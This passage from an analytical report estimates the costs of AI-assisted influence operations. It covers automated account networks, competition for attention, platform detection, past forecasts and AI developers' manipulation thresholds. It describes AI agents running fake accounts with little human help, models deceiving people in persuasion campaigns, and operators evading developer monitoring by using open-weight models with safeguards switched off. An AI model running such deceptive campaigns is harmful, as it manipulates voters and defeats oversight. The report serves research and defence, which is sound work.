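The persona row gives the threshold for working without review, because a model with a reviewer was already cheaper than an agent at $3 an hour. The thresholds for personas and accounts assume that mistakes do little damage. A careful operator with a valuable network would need much more reliable agents.

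### How the abilities affect each other

Adding up the savings in the table overstates the combined saving. A free model, an effect 1.5 times as large and half-price exposure would together cut the cost of a conversation campaign by 67%, from $73.60 to $24.20 per persuaded person. Their separate savings of 1%, 33% and 49% add up to 83%.

The dependence is clearest with automated accounts. Suppose each account in the network uses its 50 messages a month for ten conversations of five replies each. Suppose also, very generously, that the account finds a willing partner for every conversation. For $3,533 a month, an operator can run 1,000 automated accounts or about 140 staffed ones.

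| Lasting effect per conversation (assumed) | People persuaded, 140 staffed accounts | People persuaded, 1,000 automated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 70 | 500 |
| 0.5 points | 7 | 50 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Automation gains the operator 430 people if the conversations persuade well and none if they don't. Olejnik and colleagues expect AI agents to turn short bursts of propaganda into continuous operations, but a permanent network is only worth maintaining if it has an audience. They also describe "cyborg propaganda", in which real people's accounts deliver centrally shaped AI content. These accounts could provide the audience that fake accounts lack, though the operator would need to recruit their owners.

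### Competition for attention

All these figures apply when only one operator gains the abilities. If many operators gain them, they compete for the same readers. Jessica Alter, who chairs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A voter in Cleveland said she was getting up to five such messages a day.

Suppose every campaign sends ten times as many texts and the total number of replies only doubles. Each text then brings in a fifth as many replies. An exposure cost of $3.63 per conversation would rise to $18.15, and the cost per persuaded person would rise to $364. Together the campaigns would persuade twice as many people, but each would pay five times as much per person. If only one campaign held back, it would gain little, because its rivals would still be texting the same people.

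A much smaller rise in the cost of exposure would cancel the gain from better persuasion. If exposure becomes 50% more expensive, persuading one person with a model that has 1.5 times the effect costs $73, almost exactly the original figure.

### What defenders save

Defenders can use cheap models too. This calculation assumes that one account in 1,000 belongs to an influence operation and that a platform reads 50 posts from each account. Human reviewers who spend ten seconds on each post and earn $20 an hour would need 139 hours to check 1,000 accounts, which would cost about $2,800.

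GPT-6 Luna could read the same posts for about 25 cents. If it catches the fake account but also flags 1% of the genuine ones, a person has to check 11 accounts, which costs $18 at five minutes each. The platform's cost falls by more than 99%, and nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time, as it is for an operator who checks a model's posts.

Spending $18 to find and remove one account is still a bad bargain if the operator can replace it for 10 cents, but it becomes worthwhile if the account leads investigators to the rest of the network, as shared hosting did with the 70 French news sites. If each discovery exposes another 100 accounts, the cost falls to about 18 cents per account, and the operator loses followers as well as phone numbers. However, better wording can make the first account harder to find.

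An operator can escape an AI developer's monitoring by switching to an open model, but a platform can detect the operation whichever model wrote the posts. If the platform stops a third of the conversations after the operator has paid for them but before they have any effect, that cancels the gain from a model 1.5 times as persuasive.

### More persuasion or only more operators

One view is that cheaper persuasion must lead to more persuasion. An operator with a fixed budget who pays $49 per person instead of $74 persuades 50% more people. Such budgets exist, and Musser cites public contracts suggesting that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. New operators also add to the total, and some will campaign on subjects that nobody previously thought were worth paying workers for.

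The opposing view is that the extra operators mostly cancel out each other's effects. If two rivals each win over 1,000 people from the other side, and better models raise both figures to 1,500, the balance of opinion doesn't change. *Polarization by Design* (2025), an economic model of elites who can pay to shift public opinion, examines what rivals would do over time. An evenly divided public is attractive to these elites because a small push creates a majority, but the other side can reverse that majority just as cheaply when it returns to power. Competition can therefore give both sides a reason to avoid leaving the public so divided. The model assumes that persuasion works and doesn't estimate how much real campaigns change opinion.

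For mass posting, the evidence favours the second view. Operators can produce far more than they could a few years ago, but the networks that relied on their own new accounts found few real readers in 2026. Private conversation has more potential, because it has large effects in experiments and a model can replace a much less persuasive human. But an operator still has to find people willing to talk, and there is little sign that this is getting cheaper.

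Small, uncontested subjects are the most likely exception. In a national election, a covert campaign competes with parties, news media and other operators for readers. The port agency's campaign against a lease might be the only one that people in the town see. It could keep most of the benefit of a more persuasive model, because it would have no opponent to cancel its gains and little competition to raise its advertising costs.

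## How forecasts and AI developers' risk thresholds have fared

Goldstein and colleagues published their forecasts of AI-assisted influence operations in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. They drew on a workshop with 30 experts and grouped their predictions under actors, behaviour and content, following the researcher Camille François. Most of the predictions are only that something "may" happen, with no dates, quantities or probabilities. The team had high confidence in just one judgement, that language models would be useful for influence operations, and it has clearly come true.

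The seven more specific forecasts have mixed results:

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Partly true | Many kinds of operator use AI, but nobody knows how many operators there are |
| Hired firms become more important | Unknown | Firms sell AI-assisted operations, but there are no figures for their share of the market |
| Campaigns grow in scale | True | Operators publish far more |
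| Existing tactics become more efficient | Mostly true | Writing, translation and programming take less work |
| New tactics emerge | True | Models impersonate people in live conversations, and agents open and run accounts |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | True in experiments, unknown elsewhere | Nobody has measured the effect of real campaigns |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Unknown | Undiscovered operations leave no record |

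### More output from more kinds of operator

The forecast about scale has been the most clearly correct. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed well-documented operations for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. CopyCop, for example, set up more than 200 websites in 2025.

Goldstein and colleagues expected AI to make expensive tactics, such as testing messages across platforms, more efficient. There is little public evidence of this, although one Chinese team planned such tests. Savings are better documented in office work such as planning and managing staff. Anthropic found one operator building a course to teach others such a workflow.

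Anthropic's nine cases also support the forecast of more varied operators. Four involved governments or state institutions, and the rest involved private firms, lone political operators and an exiled opposition group. But investigators had documented hundreds of operations before ChatGPT existed, so the variety among these nine doesn't prove that the total has grown. The forecast about hired firms has the same problem. In two of the nine cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary work, but governments were already spending tens of millions of dollars on such firms before 2021.

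New tactics took longer to appear. In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign, although the Chinese company GoLaxy claimed in leaked papers that it could profile users and tailor messages to them. Ten months later, the New York Times report *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described hundreds of AI agents opening accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posting from them with little human help. Its sources were US officials and security researchers. The campaigns were crude, and a few hundred such agents probably fall short of the autonomous swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

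### Quality, reach and detection

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that researchers had largely overstated how sophisticated AI-assisted operations would become. They found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. One Chinese network disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN but left the CGTN logo on some images.

But careless operators are easier to catch, so a review of known cases will make operations look less skilled than they are. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that studies foreign influence, tried to avoid this bias by training software to find accounts on X that nobody had yet attributed. It compared data from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and reported that Russian and Chinese accounts now behave more like people, and use AI for images and translation instead of flooding the site with text. The company has a commercial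 interest in finding a subtle threat, and its software may mistake some real users for operators. Both reports could also be right, if some operators use AI to increase the volume of their posts while others use it to improve the quality.

Most of the operations in *Cheap Tricks* struggled to reach people, but Shadow Play may be an exception. This group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels gained 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers with more than 4,500 videos. At Google's advertising prices, that many views would cost $324,000 to $972,000. However, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say that the videos failed to gain organic engagement. If most of the views were real, this was one of the cheapest large audiences that any operator has built from nothing, but views generated by software would be worth almost nothing.

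AI did not transform the 2024 elections either, according to the companies that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy quote. Meta called AI's effect on them "modest and limited in scope". Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use that year and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. These figures include ordinary questions about the election and do not measure harm or success. DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecasts, still treated the effect on public opinion as an open question in October 2026.

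The forecast about discovery assumed that operations would be harder to spot with varied wording than with copied text. But operators have published AI-written text with telltale refusal messages and instructions still in it, and AI developers can now see operations that platforms would have missed. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by planting a known number of human-run and AI-run accounts on a consenting platform and counting how many of each its investigators find.

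Goldstein and colleagues also named five unknowns, some of which now have answers. Easy-to-use tools for generating text became available almost at once. Propagandists have had little need to build specialized models, because general-purpose ones write well enough. A norm against using models for propaganda has not restrained Russia, Iran or China.

The biggest gap in the forecasts concerns how propaganda reaches people. Goldstein and colleagues recognised that propagandists need a way to distribute their text, but none of the seven forecasts addressed the price of getting people's attention. They also considered only generated text, so they did not foresee chatbots repeating a planted accusation to voters, as Google's and Microsoft's did in Texas in October 2026.

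### OpenAI drops persuasion, then brings part of it back

AI developers also make forecasts when they decide which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. In its first framework for these decisions, from late 2023, OpenAI graded each of four risks from low to critical: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, none of which is persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (the public rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

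The new criteria help explain the decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Researchers can measure persuasion, but propaganda is old and its effects on opinion mostly fade within months, so persuasion could fail two of the five tests. However, even an effect that lasts only a week can change the result of an election held that week, and the result stands after voters change their minds back.

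OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun work on another version of the framework.

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its formal rules in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference in that category. It sets out three tiers with examples for cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, and calls its approach to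 manipulation exploratory.

OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is a better way to address influence operations than testing it beforehand. The evidence partly supports this, since a test before release can't show whether an operator has a way to reach an audience, such as its own radio station. But monitoring covers only a developer's own customers, and the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described ran on Chinese open-weight models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off.

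### Google's threshold and Anthropic's rules

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold specifically for manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the current wording. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably lead to severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI.

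Google runs early-warning tests to check whether its models are approaching its risk thresholds. If a model passes an alert level set below a threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the threshold and prepares a response. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It also considers whether other public models can already do the same, in which case releasing one more adds little risk.

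The framework does not quantify "substantially". Current models shift opinions by about 13 points in conversations with paid participants, but outsiders can't tell whether Google would consider that enough. Google labels this level exploratory too.

To develop its tests, Google DeepMind (2026) ran experiments that measured people's attitudes before and after they interacted with a model, and their later behavior. It randomly assigned participants to a baseline group without AI or to one of two groups with a model that researchers had steered, either explicitly or less explicitly. The experiments covered both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it). Efficacy matters more for an influence operation because the operator supplies the intent to manipulate.

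Anthropic relies on usage rules to limit influence operations. The thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and the company leaves less catastrophic harms to its Usage Policy and its research on society. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered rules on deceptive campaigns from four sections into one, which took effect on November 12. The new section forbids hiding who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, and building tools for such campaigns. Unlike a capability threshold, it applies to weak and strong models alike. It also covers programming, which was most of what Claude did for the fake-account platform aimed at Malaysia.

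| Developer | Rule on manipulation in late 2026 | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named as a systemic risk, handled mainly by monitoring | None published |
| Google | Exploratory capability level | Effect on beliefs and behaviour, with no published number |
| Anthropic | Ban on deceptive campaigns | None, since the rule concerns use |

### An effect on one person is not a cost

Google's threshold concerns a model's persuasion effect on someone already talking to it, which is one term in the cost per persuaded person. A model that lets one supervisor run ten times as many accounts could make mass posting much cheaper without coming closer to the threshold.

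A model's persuasive effect can also rise enough to cause alarm while an influence operation remains hard to carry out. Suppose an operator wants to win over 50,000 voters through private conversations. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the operator needs a million conversations, which cost $3.7 million at $3.68 each. A model with twice the effect halves both figures. But in the small test that Chen and colleagues ran on Meta's platforms, only one in 264 people who saw the invitation started to chat. At that rate, the operator would have to reach 264 million people with the first model and 132 million with the second, which is about half the adults in the United States.

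Measuring the effect is still worthwhile because developers can test it before release, while the price of attention depends on advertisers, platforms and the public. The effect is also the right measure when exposure is free, as it would be for anyone who gained control of a popular chatbot.

Any threshold based on changes in people's beliefs will miss operations with other aims. Jackson and Hendrix say Russian campaigns now rarely try to change what people believe. The Clemson researchers they interviewed also tracked Google searches related to the false stories about Zelenskyy. By that measure, a story succeeds if people look it up, whether or not they believe it.

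### How to measure uplift properly

Uplift, the difference AI makes to a given operator, is hard to judge from real cases. Investigators can see what an operator did with a model, but they have to guess what the operator would have done without it. An experiment could replace that guess with a comparison group.

In such an experiment, researchers would recruit teams of operators with similar experience and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Teams without AI should keep everything else a real operator has, including free translation and scheduling software, or the study will exaggerate AI's benefit. A third group could use only open-weight models, which would show what a closed model adds for operators who could use an open-weight one instead.

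Every team would get the same budget and the same harmless cause, such as a change to library opening hours. The budget would have to cover wages, accounts, advertising and computing at realistic prices. The audience would be people who had agreed to spend a few weeks on a private social network where they might encounter hidden campaigns. They would learn the details afterwards. They would also see ordinary posts and be free to ignore everything, so teams would have to compete for their attention.

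Suppose there are 20 teams with AI and 20 without, each with $5,000 and its own community of 2,000 people, and 20 more communities with no campaign. Researchers would survey everyone, including people who never saw a message, before the campaign, just after it and some months later. The results might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI, wider reach | With AI, stronger messages |
|---|---|---|---|
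| People exposed per community | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Lasting effect on those exposed | 4 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| People persuaded | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost per persuaded person | $250 | $125 | $125 |

AI halves the cost in each of the last two columns, but a test of persuasiveness would detect only the improvement in the last column. The researchers would therefore need to record exposure and spending as well as opinions.

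The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. When opinion is evenly divided, researchers need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference in support. The 20 communities per group in this example provide 40,000. The number needed rises because members of a community influence each other, but falls if researchers survey people beforehand. Paying 120,000 participants $5 each would cost $600,000, and the teams' budgets would add $200,000. Detecting a difference of 0.05 points, the effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for a real video advertisement, would require almost 16 million people per group. This kind of experiment can therefore compare methods under favourable conditions, but it can't detect effects as small as those real campaigns may have.

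Several studies already supply parts of the design:

| Study | What it compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | People who met a steered model and people in a non-AI baseline | Teams of operators, budgets, the cost of attention |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbots and a campaign video, with the price of reaching people | Costs and opinions from the same audience |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | Models and skilled people arguing for the same policies | People working with AI, an audience free to ignore them |
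| Wack and colleagues, 2025 | One real propaganda site before and after it adopted AI | Spending, a similar site that kept copying, the site's real readers |
| Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated campaigns and matching runs without operators | A human audience, operators without AI |

Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring the cost per persuaded person, because they counted both the cost of the model and the cost of getting people's attention. A useful next study would survey people who answer the advertisement, including a randomly chosen group who talk to the chatbot about a different topic. That would test the most doubtful assumption in the $74 estimate, that volunteers recruited through Meta ads respond as strongly as paid participants.

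### Indicators worth tracking

Forecasters don't have to wait for a large experiment. Each of these figures is observable from outside an operation and informs one term in the cost equation:

| Indicator | Cost term | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| Price of verifying an account by phone | Account | 8 to 11 cents on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok |
| Fake accounts that platforms remove in tests | Replacement | 50% in 2025, up from 13% in 2024 |
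| Accounts per member of staff | Account upkeep | About 300 in the Emirati network |
| Highest Breakout rating reached through an operation's own accounts | People exposed | Category Three in 2026 |
| Price of an opt-in conversation | Exposure | $3.68 in February 2025 |
| Share of the persuasion effect left after about a month | Share that lasts | 36% to 57% |

The price of an opt-in conversation deserves more attention than the price of verification. If verification became ten times as expensive, the monthly bill for the automated network of 1,000 accounts described earlier would rise by only 8%, whereas any change in the price of a conversation directly affects the cost per persuaded person.

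A rise in breakout ratings may mean only that investigators are looking harder. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported before the November vote that US officials feared AI-planned campaigns against the midterms, though it was not clear that any were under way. Counting such warnings would measure officials' concern rather than the campaigns' reach. A fairer measure would track the same kind of operation each year and record how many investigators were looking for it.

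The price of a conversation is cheap to track. Around $1,400 in advertising would pay for about 380 conversations, compared with the 55 that Chen and colleagues had, and reduce the margin of error to roughly 10%. Anyone who repeated the same test every year could then make a testable forecast, such as that an opt-in conversation will cost less than $1.80 by the end of 2027.
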